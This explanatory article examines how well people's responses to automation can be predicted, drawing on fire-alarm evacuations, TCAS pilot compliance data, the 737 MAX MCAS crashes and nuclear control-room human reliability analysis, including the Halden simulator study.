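# How well can people's responses to automation be predicted? Evidence from simple systems and its implications for AI

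## What does it mean to predict how people respond to automation?

Automation means giving a machine a task that a person used to do. Human factors is the field that studies how people work with such machines, and much of it involves predicting what they will do. An engineer who installs an alarm, an autopilot or a decision aid has to assume something about how people will respond to it, and regulators often accept a system as safe based on that assumption. The fire alarm in an office block is one of the simplest cases.

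Automatic fire alarms in London are nearly always false. London Fire Brigade's *Keeping Communities Safe* (2024) reports that crews attended around 52,000 false automatic alarms between April 2023 and March 2024. Fewer than one in a hundred calls from non-residential alarms that year turned out to be a fire, according to the brigade's figures. In October 2024 the brigade stopped attending automatic alarms in most non-residential buildings during the day, unless a person also rings to report a fire. What the people inside do therefore matters more than it did, including who leaves when a daytime alarm sounds and how soon.

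The notice on the wall usually calls for everyone to leave at once. Proulx (1994), in *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm*, filmed drills in four mid-rise apartment buildings where all the printed procedures called for occupants to leave or move to a refuge. The occupants had received a memo that a drill was coming that week. They started to evacuate between 30 seconds and more than 24 minutes after the alarm, and most of those who heard it started at about two and a half minutes. These times don't carry over to the London office, because people expecting a drill are in a different situation from people whose alarm has rung for nothing all year. But they do show that a one-line instruction is a poor guide to when people will start to leave.

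### Compliance, reliance, complacency and bias

A simple automated system is a device with a narrow function, fixed rules and few possible outputs. A fire alarm, for example, either rings or stays silent. Its operators are the people who use it, monitor it or can override it, including the fire warden at the control panel and the clerk at a desk.

Even a good detector can produce a run of false alarms if the event it detects is rare. Imagine a building with one fire in 10,000 days, an alarm that catches 99 per cent of fires, and steam or dust that sets it off on 1 per cent of the days without one. The alarm will ring about once for a fire and about 100 times for nothing. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same argument about cars, where collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly warn of nothing. Designers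 also deliberately accept more false alarms in order to miss as few dangerous events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as a "fail-safe approach", in which they set the alarm's threshold very low.

Compliance is acting when the system gives an alert or a recommendation, as when a clerk leaves because the fire bell rings. Reliance is leaving a task to the system, including taking no action when it is silent, as when the clerk works all morning without checking the corridor for smoke. The distinction came out of an experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), whose results hinted that people's trust in a warning system has these two dimensions. Meyer then made it part of a general analysis of warnings in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. The distinction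 matters for prediction because compliance can change without reliance changing, and vice versa. A hundred false alarms are a reason to doubt the bell when it rings but not when it is silent, whereas one missed fire is a reason to doubt its silence. Whether people actually respond in these two separate ways has to be tested. Over-reliance is relying on a system more than its reliability warrants.

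Complacency is checking an automated system less often than is justified by its reliability and the harm a missed failure could do. Suppose the warden ought to test the detectors every week but, after two years without a fault, tests them every other month. Calling that complacent requires working out how often she should have tested them. Without that standard, the word means only that something went wrong later. Complacency also depends on the situation as well as the person. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, links it to having other tasks that compete for attention.

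Automation bias is following wrong automated advice, which the same review calls an error of commission, or missing a problem because the system did not report it, which it calls an error of omission. A warden makes an error of commission if the panel shows a fire on the third floor and she sends people down a staircase where she can see smoke. A clerk who smells burning but keeps typing, assuming the alarm would have rung if there were a fire, makes an error of omission. Leaving the building on a false alarm is hardly automation bias if nothing in the room contradicts the alarm.

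### Four kinds of human model

A human model is any explicit statement of how people will behave. The crudest kind is a fixed assumption, such as "everyone leaves when the alarm rings" or "everyone is moving within two minutes". Facilitiesnet's *3 Fire Safety Myths*, an article for building managers, lists the belief that people always evacuate as a myth. It says people may stay because they don't recognise the signal, don't know the proper response, no longer trust the alarm after nuisance alarms, or can't hear it. Fixed assumptions are easy to disprove, though, because anyone can time an evacuation.

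An error probability predicts how likely a person is to fail at a task, rather than what everyone will do. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for estimating this probability for a defined task. An analyst might start with a probability of 0.01 that a warden fails to call the fire brigade during a fire, then multiply it by five because this warden is new and short of time. The result, 0.05, is a human error probability (HEP). Inexperience and time pressure are performance-shaping factors, the conditions that an HRA method uses to raise or lower the probability.

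With records of past behaviour an analyst can fit a statistical model instead. Here the data would be who left and who stayed at many alarms, together with whatever might explain the difference. One common form, logistic regression, gives the probability of leaving after *n* recent false alarms as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − bn))

where the analyst chooses *a* and *b* to match the records as closely as possible. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 (invented values), the chance of leaving is 73 per cent with no recent false alarms and 12 per cent after six. Past experience of fire could go in as well. *Behavioural responses to fire alarm in high-rise buildings in Hong Kong*, a survey of 327 occupants, suggests that people who have been through a building fire respond sooner, though these were answers to a questionnaire and nobody timed the respondents leaving.

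*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) describes a related but more elaborate model, the lens model, which uses two regressions on the same cues. One relates the cues (such as smoke or colleagues putting on coats) to the person's judgement, and the other relates them to what was actually true. Comparing the two shows where a person gives a cue too much weight.

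The most ambitious kind of model simulates the mental process itself. Cognitive architectures are computer programs that predict behaviour by simulating perception, memory and choice. For evacuation, *Binary Decision Process in Pre-Evacuation Behavior* (Wang, Luh and colleagues, 2025) simulates the wait before people decide to move. It starts from a standard model of opinion dynamics, in which each person repeatedly shifts towards a weighted average of their own and others' opinions. Someone whose inclination to leave is 0.2, and who gives equal weight to herself and to a colleague at 0.8, moves to 0.5. A stubborn person gives most of the weight to herself. A second component turns the graded inclination into a decision to stay or go. A simulation like this can produce a whole floor of people each waiting for somebody else to stand up, which a regression on individuals would probably miss.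 However, the modeller has to specify how stubborn each person is and who listens to whom.

Wang and Pinto also cover descriptive and formal models, which don't produce numbers. Descriptive models give a qualitative account of behaviour, and formal models let an engineer prove that a system always has a given safety property. The proof holds only for the behaviour that the model allows, so if the model assumes that everyone leaves within two minutes, the proof doesn't cover cases where someone takes longer.

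### What counts as a good prediction

A prediction is worth testing if someone states it before the event and an observer could find it false. It can be right in some respects and wrong in others, and people who argue about whether human behaviour is predictable are often talking about different respects.

A prediction can give the direction of a change in behavior without giving its size. The Star's *The alarms that cried wolf* (2026) quotes an expert who expects residents to become "a little less responsive" with each false alarm. Similarly, *The effects of three environmental factors on building evacuation time* mentions a fire in a New York apartment building where residents did not react immediately to the alarm after earlier false ones. But "less responsive" could mean a delay of ten seconds or ten minutes. *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications* recounts an unannounced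 drill at an underground station, where evacuation took up to 9 minutes with an alarm alone and between 1 and 7 minutes with voice messages, staff directions or visual displays. A prediction that more information would speed people up would have been right, but if smoke fills the exit after five minutes, an engineer also needs to know whether evacuation will take 1 minute or 7.

A model can also predict the average correctly and be wrong about most individuals. Suppose ten people start to leave an office after 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3, 4 and 10 minutes. The mean is 2.5 minutes, but a model that predicts 2.5 minutes for everybody comes within half a minute for only two of them. If the staircase becomes impassable after five minutes, the model predicts that everyone gets out in time, when in fact one person is still inside. Whiting (2005), in *A Review of International Research Efforts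 Related to Occupant Pre-movement Behaviour*, notes that the time before people set off can vary enormously between individuals and situations, so a spread like this would not be unusual.

Probabilities have the same weakness, though it is harder to see. Suppose 30 people in a building of 100 leave at every alarm and the other 70 never do. A model that gives each person an independent 30 per cent chance of leaving at each alarm will predict the average turnout correctly. But it also implies that about 97 people will have left at least once after ten alarms, when the true number is still 30. An average may be all that a fire brigade needs to plan its staffing, but a safety assessment usually depends on the people who are far from the average.

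A model can fit old data without being able to predict new data. A list of every occupant's start time in Proulx's four buildings fits her data perfectly but is no use in a fifth building. Models with enough adjustable numbers can have a milder form of this problem. Out-of-sample prediction tests for it by using data that were not used to build or tune the model. These data can come from held-back occupants of the same four buildings or, in increasingly different conditions, from a fifth building, a drill without a memo, or a real fire. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next.

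Even an out-of-sample score needs a baseline for comparison. If 90 people in 100 ignore the alarm, the rule "nobody leaves" is right 90 per cent of the time, so a sophisticated model that is right 88 per cent of the time is less accurate than that simple rule. For predicted probabilities, a fair check is calibration, which means that people left on about 30 per cent of the occasions when the model gave a 30 per cent chance of leaving.

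Models that predict behavior from states of mind such as trust, boredom or complacency have a subtler problem. Wang and Pinto find these states useful in engineering models but concede that the states are hard to define precisely and to measure directly. If an investigator's only evidence that a warden was complacent is that she missed the fault, then complacency can't have predicted the miss. The investigator needs a measure of complacency taken beforehand, such as how often she looked at the panel.

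### From radar watches to misuse and disuse

An early version of the question arose during the Second World War, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals during long watches. Volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They detected fewer of these after the first half-hour. Mackworth was studying vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, but his work became relevant to automation as control systems took over tasks and people were left to watch.

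*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens when a designer thinks the operator is unreliable and automates as much as possible. The paper is mostly about process plants, where operators control things like temperature and flow. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, this means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

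Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill decays without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become a novice again. Knowledge, too, becomes harder to recall the less people use it. Taking over also requires knowing what the plant is doing right now. Manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who must suddenly take over from a computer has not had that time. Operators face these problems when something is already wrong and the job is harder than usual.

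Monitoring automation is also difficult. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. This claim is stronger than Mackworth's result, since people who detect fewer signals over time still detect some. Bainbridge also argued, independently of this claim, that operators cannot check in real time whether the computer is deciding correctly, because it was brought in to decide faster and take more into account than they can. An alarm can monitor the process for the operator, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the largest investment in training.

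By the standards above, this is a prediction of direction. It has a mechanism and a fairly surprising implication, that people will handle failures worse as automation becomes more reliable. Bainbridge did not estimate the size of the effect, so an engineer cannot use her account to work out how much skill is lost after a given number of months of monitoring. She did propose remedies that would test the mechanism, such as a short period of hands-on control in every shift or practice on a simulator, though she noted that unforeseen faults cannot be simulated. If regular practice made no difference to how well people took over, that would be evidence against her account of skill. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies the idea to the field of human factors itself, where the usual solutions of training, procedures, design and more automation can also enlarge the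 problem they address.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could help. They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, often because designers trade misses against false alarms without considering how rare the dangerous event is. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance, and it can lead to both misuse and disuse. By this definition, whoever set the office alarm's threshold is partly responsible for people ignoring it.

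*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes real cases of both misuse and disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. An engineer with a new device wants to know beforehand which of these outcomes to expect. Parasuraman and Riley listed trust, mental workload and risk among the influences on use, but added that the use of automation is difficult to predict because these factors interact and people differ so much.

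## Do trained people respond to automated alerts as designers assume?

Airline pilots' responses to automated alerts should be among the easiest for designers to predict. Pilots train for the alerts, procedures prescribe the response, and an instruction to climb is clearer than a fire bell, which an office clerk may not understand. Radar also records what the aircraft does next, so researchers can compare pilots' responses with what designers expected.

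### The standard pilot

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is mandatory worldwide on large passenger and cargo aircraft. It tracks nearby traffic and estimates how soon each aircraft will reach its closest point. When one becomes a threat, TCAS issues a traffic alert, which prepares the pilots and helps them look for the other aircraft. It may then issue a resolution advisory, an instruction to change or limit vertical speed, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute".

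The designers of TCAS had to assume how quickly pilots would act on an advisory to decide how early to issue it. Their fixed assumption is that the pilot starts to manoeuvre after 5 seconds and then accelerates vertically at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. Londner and Moss (2018), in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, explain that TCAS uses this assumption to select and time its advisories, so any different response can increase the risk of collision.

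A climb of 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second, and accelerating at 0.25 g adds about 8 feet per second each second. From level flight, the standard pilot therefore reaches the required climb rate about 8 seconds after the advisory. A pilot who starts 5 seconds later than the standard pilot but otherwise responds identically will be 125 feet lower once both are climbing at the full rate. Safety analysts define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so those 5 seconds can make the difference between a near collision and a miss.

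Rules differ on when pilots may ignore an advisory. US crews should normally comply, but may decline if they believe complying would endanger the flight, or if they can see the other aircraft and are sure they can stay clear of it. FOCA's *Resolution advisories* (2025), a notice from the Swiss aviation regulator, describes a stricter duty to obey at once, even against an instruction from air traffic control.

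### What the European radar data show

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across much of Europe, used a year of radar recordings to check how pilots respond to advisories. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) reported 1,373 advisories in over nine million flight hours, or one every 6,567 hours. The study took the first advisory each aircraft received and, if it lasted at least eight seconds, scored the pilot's response at that point. Pilots had followed 38 per cent of these advisories. In 24 per cent the response was too weak, in 4 per cent it was excessive, and in 34 per cent the aircraft was moving opposite to the required direction. At twelve seconds, pilots had followed 55 per cent of the advisories that were still active.

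The "opposite" figure is probably mostly an artefact of the scoring. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of controllers and pilots, repeated the figure and called the trend alarming.

About two-thirds of the advisories were instructions to level off. TCAS typically issues these when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is at the next level, 1,000 feet away. If a pilot climbing at 2,100 feet per minute responds exactly as the designers assume, he or she does nothing for 5 seconds and then slows the climb at 0.25 g. Eight seconds after the advisory, the aircraft is still climbing at about 660 feet per minute. An analyst who looks only at the vertical speed at that moment may score the aircraft as flying the wrong way.

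After receiving comments on the first edition, EUROCONTROL revised the study. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, removed duplicate encounters, corrected some calculations and gave new totals of 1,503 advisories, including 1,256 first advisories. They kept the original scoring as Method A and added a Method B, which allows for a 5-second reaction time, acceleration at 0.25 g and some error in the radar data. Under Method B, a response is opposite only if the vertical speed changes in the wrong direction after the advisory. The two methods give these percentages for first advisories:

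| Scoring | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, 8 seconds | 38 | 24 | not separate | 34 | 4 |
| Method A, 12 seconds | 55 | 17 | not separate | 17 | 11 |
| Method B, 8 seconds | 55 | 31 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Method B, 12 seconds | 54 | 28 | 6 | 1 | 11 |

Method A counts 348 opposite responses at eight seconds, 315 of them to level-off advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A over-counts these responses, but say that only recordings from the aircraft could confirm it. IATA, the airlines' trade association, now recommends "Method B" indicators and planned to add them to its flight-data dashboard in 2025. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a reference article last modified in March 2025, gives results from both methods and lists the February 2022 edition as the latest.

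Method B tests the designers' assumption almost directly, because it uses the same 5 seconds and 0.25 g. By this standard, a little over half of the pilots responded as assumed and about 40 per cent did less. Most of those who did less moved in the right direction, but too slowly or not far enough. Method B's overall figures cover 894 advisories, against 1,032 for Method A, but the compliance rate is almost the same in a breakdown by country of registration that covers 1,029 advisories.

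Compliance differed greatly between types of advisory. At eight seconds under Method B, pilots were following 69 per cent of level-off advisories issued during a descent or similar manoeuvre and 62 per cent of those issued during a climb, but only 30 per cent of advisories to climb and 34 per cent of advisories to descend. One likely reason is that a level-off only brings forward something the pilot was about to do anyway, whereas a climb or descent often means abandoning the planned path. Compliance with climb advisories partly fits this explanation. Pilots followed 40 per cent of them when the aircraft was already climbing and 25 per cent when it was descending, but only 2 out of 22 in level flight.

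Airline crews complied more often than business-jet crews, at 59 per cent against 40 per cent. The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. A common explanation, that they can see the other aircraft and decide they don't need to act, can't be the whole explanation. Seeing other aircraft is easier at low altitude, but under Method A the response was also too weak in 20 of the 28 climb advisories above 29,000 feet.

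Radar is also an imprecise way to test a 5-second assumption. The tracking system updates every 4 seconds and the advisory messages carry no timestamp, so analysts cannot tell exactly when an advisory began. The system also smooths altitude and vertical speed to give controllers a steady display. A further 144 advisories set limits on vertical speed that the radar messages did not include, so analysts could not score them. Flight recorders would give better data, but airlines rarely share it.

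### How compliance depends on the encounter

US radar data show that pilots' responses vary between encounters, which makes a single compliance rate less useful. Londner and Moss analysed 80,955 encounters, recorded mostly around large airports between 2008 and 2016, in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. Pilots complied in 56 per cent of encounters, well above the European rate for the same types of advisory. But the test was much easier, because it required only about a quarter of the vertical speed that TCAS calls for and allowed almost twice as long.

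They then built a Bayesian network, which is a map of which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached. An algorithm searched for a structure that represented the data well. In the network they chose, compliance depends directly on five features of the encounter:

- whether the advisory reverses the aircraft's current vertical direction
- whether the two aircraft are approaching parallel runways
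- whether the instruction is to climb or to descend
- how far apart the aircraft are horizontally
- how fast the aircraft is already climbing or descending

The result is a table that gives the probability of compliance for each combination of these features. The probabilities range from 4.4 to 99.98 per cent, and both extremes come from almost the same situation. Two aircraft are landing on parallel runways less than a nautical mile apart, and the one that receives the advisory is descending at 500 to 1,000 feet per minute. If the advisory is to climb, the pilot has to abandon the landing to comply, and the probability is 4.4 per cent. If it is to descend, the probability is 99.98 per cent, but the aircraft is already descending faster than the 400 feet per minute that counts as compliance, so the pilot can comply by continuing to land. The higher figure may therefore not reflect any response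 to the advisory.

Compliance also varied widely in more ordinary encounters, away from parallel approaches. Pilots in roughly level flight complied with 70 per cent of climb advisories when the other aircraft was two to three nautical miles away, 57 per cent at one to two miles, and 39 per cent at less than a mile. Londner and Moss suggest that compliance fell at shorter range because those advisories tend to come at lower speeds and altitudes, where pilots are more likely to see the traffic.

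They measured the table's accuracy by taking the difference between the predicted probability of compliance and the outcome of each encounter, counting compliance as 1 and non-compliance as 0. The root-mean-square error, a kind of average in which large errors weigh more, was 0.39. Predicting 56 per cent for every encounter would give an error of √(0.56 × 0.44), or about 0.50. Knowing the circumstances of an encounter therefore improves predictions considerably, though much uncertainty about the individual pilot remains. Part of the improvement presumably comes from easy cases such as the landings above. Both errors were calculated on the data used to build the model, not on new encounters.

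An earlier, independent simulator study of parallel approaches found 40 per cent compliance, close to the 45 per cent that the radar recorded for such approaches. A simulator can apparently predict average compliance fairly well when it reproduces the situation pilots will face.

### Why the average can understate the risk

Even a correct average can give the wrong answer about safety. Suppose that following an advisory cuts the risk of collision to a tenth, and that there are two equally common types of encounter. One type carries 90 per cent of the total risk and the other carries 10 per cent. Pilots comply in 30 per cent of the dangerous encounters and 82 per cent of the safer ones, so average compliance is 56 per cent. (All these numbers are invented, apart from the average.)

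An analyst who applies 56 per cent to every encounter will calculate the remaining risk as 1 − 0.9 × 0.56, or about 50 per cent of what it would be without the system. Treating the two types separately gives

0.9 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.30) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.82) ≈ 0.68

so 68 per cent of the risk remains. If the two compliance rates were the other way round, only 31 per cent would remain, although average compliance would still be 56 per cent. The number that matters is compliance weighted by risk, which is 35 per cent in the original example.

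Londner and Moss looked for this effect in nearly four million simulated encounters, weighted by how likely each was to occur. They compared their table with a flat compliance rate of 66 per cent, the table's average for these encounters. They measured the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. Compliance tended to be lowest where it would have helped most, and using the table instead of the flat rate raised the risk ratio by 21 per cent when both aircraft had TCAS and by 11 per cent when only one did.

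The exact size of this effect is uncertain. In the simulated encounters where compliance mattered most, the two aircraft were typically flying level and head-on. The table's probabilities for these encounters came partly from real aircraft flying parallel to each other, whose pilots could probably see the traffic and safely ignore the advisory. Pilots on a real collision course might comply more often, in which case 21 per cent is too high. The simulation also assumed that every pilot who complied did so with the standard delay and acceleration. The European data suggest that many respond more weakly, so the total risk may be higher than either version of the model implies.

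A low compliance rate doesn't by itself mean that pilots are behaving dangerously. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51 per cent of US advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude, and 12 per cent came during approaches to parallel runways. A pilot who has the other aircraft in sight on a parallel approach has a good reason not to abort the landing. Departing from a European level-off advisory can be similarly safe. In close encounters where TCAS told a climbing aircraft to level off, the average vertical separation was 872 feet for responses that Method A scored as opposite and 615 feet for those it scored as followed, because many of the "opposite" pilots had levelled off later, as planned.

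The results were different for advisories to descend. Average separation in the close encounters was 407 feet when pilots followed the advisory and 60 feet when they flew the opposite way, but these averages come from only four and two cases, respectively. The US recordings also contain few encounters that would have ended in a near collision without TCAS, so most of the data on compliance come from encounters where it mattered little. Pilots might comply much more in a real emergency, or they might carry over a habit of not complying from the many advisories that turned out not to matter.

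### MCAS and the missing alerts

The TCAS assumption can at least be checked against radar data from thousands of ordinary flights. No such record exists for a failure that almost never happens, so the manufacturer has to rely on judgement and simulator tests, as Boeing had to with the 737 MAX.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions these tended to pitch the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal surface on the tail. MCAS activated in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when either of two sensors measured a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. But if the high reading persisted,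 MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they used the switches. One faulty sensor could therefore cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in this way, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 with 189 people on board and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 with 157. Nobody survived either crash. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, examines how Boeing had predicted that pilots would respond to MCAS moving the stabiliser when it shouldn't. It lists four assumptions, which were consistent with rules and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA):

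- Pilots will readily recognise the problem and can counteract it by using the flight controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it will not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots will act immediately to reduce any increased force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Trained crews will follow the procedure they have memorised for the failure.

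The relevant memorised procedure, for a runaway stabiliser, includes switching off the electric trim with two cutout switches and then trimming by hand. Boeing expected pilots to cope, so it classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". This classification determines how strict the safety requirements are for the equipment, procedures and training, so Boeing's optimistic prediction about pilots also lowered the standard the design had to meet.

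Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column become heavier. But the engineers did not simulate a cause, such as a faulty sensor, so the pilots had none of the other warnings that the crews faced on the real flights. There, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing tested whether pilots could handle a moving stabiliser, but the crews on the real flights first had to work out that the stabiliser was their most urgent problem.

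Three crews faced this failure, and each responded differently. The first flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before the crash. They countered several nose-down movements with electric trim, and then the captain turned the electric trim off with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and flew to their destination using manual trim.

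The next day's crew also countered the movements with electric trim. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

The Ethiopian Airlines captain partly countered the first movement and fully countered the second, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down. The crew discussed the cutout switches and, judging by the flight data, used them. They then had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the data show two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the electric trim was back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the aircraft began to dive.

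Boeing correctly predicted that pilots would re-trim, as all three crews did, but it was wrong about how completely they would do so and how soon they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and carry out the whole procedure. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect the pilots' response. The Ethiopian crash also casts doubt on instructions as a remedy, because it happened four months after the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight.

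The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. For the 737 MAX and other large aircraft, it asked the agency to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure and reduce the danger when pilots don't respond as assumed. It also recommended cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent.

The FAA's first major change was to the aircraft. In November 2020 it allowed the 737 MAX to return to service with software that compares both sensors and activates MCAS only once for each high reading, so safety depends less on pilots responding quickly. The next month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to require safety assessments that consider realistic pilot response times.

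Manufacturers who are required to make realistic assumptions about how pilots will respond still need a way to find out what is realistic. A joint study by the FAA and industry warned in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular aircraft design. By 2019 the NTSB thought that more rigorous methods probably existed, but certification did not require manufacturers to use them. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop such methods with human-factors experts and then write them into its rules.

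## How well do expert methods predict human error in control rooms?

The nuclear industry has long had methods of the kind that the NTSB wanted for aviation. In 1983 Swain and Guttmann published a handbook for one of them, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Nuclear risk assessments need an error probability because the outcome of many accidents depends on the control-room crew as well as the equipment. Suppose a fault that the crew must correct occurs once in 1,000 years of operation. It goes uncorrected once in 50,000 years if the crew has a 2 per cent chance of failing, but once in 2,000 years if the chance is 50 per cent.

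A control-room crew has a much more complicated job than a pilot responding to TCAS. The crew works together through long written procedures, reading many instruments in a plant whose condition keeps changing. Tests of human reliability analysis (HRA) in control rooms therefore measure how well experts can predict performance in a complex job, rather than responses to one simple device such as an alarm.

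### From a task description to a probability

An HRA analyst first defines a failure precisely, for example "the crew does not isolate the damaged steam generator within 25 minutes". The analyst then studies the procedures, instruments and training, judges which conditions will help or hinder the crew, and turns those judgements into a human error probability (HEP).

SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses in several regulatory applications, is one of the simplest methods. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), the NRC's report on the first major test of HRA predictions against real crews, describes how it works. The analyst starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do) or 0.001 for action (carrying it out). The analyst then rates eight performance-shaping factors and, as in the fire-warden example, multiplies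 the starting probability by a number for each rating.

Take a diagnosis under high stress in a highly complex situation, with illustrative multipliers of 2 for the stress and 5 for the complexity:

HEP = 0.01 × 2 × 5 = 0.1

A second analyst looks at the same task and sees normal stress (×1), moderate complexity (×2) and a very experienced crew (×0.5):

HEP = 0.01 × 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.01

The two results differ by a factor of ten, although neither analyst made an arithmetic mistake. Anyone can trace how the ratings became a probability, but checking whether the ratings were right is much harder.

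Other methods depend more on time. In ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, the analyst estimates how long the crew has and subtracts the time needed to carry out the action, which leaves the time for diagnosis. A standard curve gives the probability that the crew fails to reach a diagnosis in that time, and the analyst adds the probability of a mistake in carrying out the action. ASEP also lets the analyst leave out diagnosis, and this option turned out to matter a great deal.

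With ATHEANA and the French utility EDF's method, MERMOS, analysts instead describe specific ways a crew could go wrong and the circumstances that would lead to each. They then use expert judgement to assign probabilities to these scenarios. This can capture circumstances missing from a fixed list of factors, but outsiders will find the resulting probabilities difficult to check.

Many accidents require the crew to take several actions in a row, and a crew that has failed at one may be more likely to fail at the next. Analysts usually allow for this by raising the estimated probability of the later failure. In one SPAR-H analysis, the adjustment raised a human error probability from 0.058 to 0.19. The increase matches THERP's formula for "moderate dependence", which replaces a probability *p* with (1 + 6*p*)/7.

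### The Halden experiment

Developers had built most of these methods without testing them against the performance of real crews. The international study tested them with data from a 2006 experiment at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators, all from the same plant, worked through an easy and a complex version of each of two accidents. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions. For each task, they estimated the human error probability, named the factors they expected to matter, and described how the crews would behave.

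The organisers kept the comparison blind. The crews did not know which accidents they would face, the Halden staff analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before seeing any results. The analysts could not visit the plant or interview the crews, but they all received the same information and could ask questions.

In the first accident, a tube breaks inside one of the plant's three steam generators. The generators use hot water from the reactor to boil a separate supply of water, so a broken tube lets radioactive water leak into that supply. The crew has to identify and isolate the damaged generator, cool the reactor, lower its pressure and stop the emergency injection of water. In the complex version, a steam pipe also breaks, and the radiation readings that would normally reveal the leak do not work.

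In the second accident, the steam generators lose their water supply and begin to boil dry. If the crew cannot restore the supply, it has to cool the reactor directly by opening relief valves and pumping in water, a method called "bleed and feed". The procedure tells the crew to start when the water level in two generators falls below 12 per cent, or when the reactor's pressure gets too high. In the complex version, two of the three level gauges are faulty and never show less than 12 per cent, so a crew that relied on the level gauges would never start.

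The table shows how many crews failed at each task. The difficulty ratings also reflect near misses and other problems the experimenters saw.

| Task | Crews that failed | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Broken tube** | | |
| Shut off a leaking valve shown as closed (complex) | 7 of 7 | Very difficult |
| Isolate the generator (complex) | 7 of 14 | Difficult |
| Lower the pressure (complex) | 2 of 14 | Somewhat difficult |
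| Lower the pressure (easy) | 1 of 14 | Somewhat difficult |
| Isolate the generator (easy) | 1 of 14 | Easy to somewhat difficult |
| Cool the reactor (easy) | 1 of 14 | Easy to somewhat difficult |
| Cool the reactor (complex) | 0 of 14 | Easy to somewhat difficult |
| Shut off a leaking valve shown as open (complex) | 0 of 7 | Easy |
| Stop the water injection (easy) | 0 of 14 | Very easy |
| **Lost water supply** | | |
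| Start bleed and feed before the generators dry out (complex) | 7 of 10 | Very difficult |
| Start it within 25 minutes of drying out (complex) | 0 of 7 | Somewhat difficult to difficult |
| Start it before the generators dry out (easy) | 0 of 10 | Easy to somewhat difficult |

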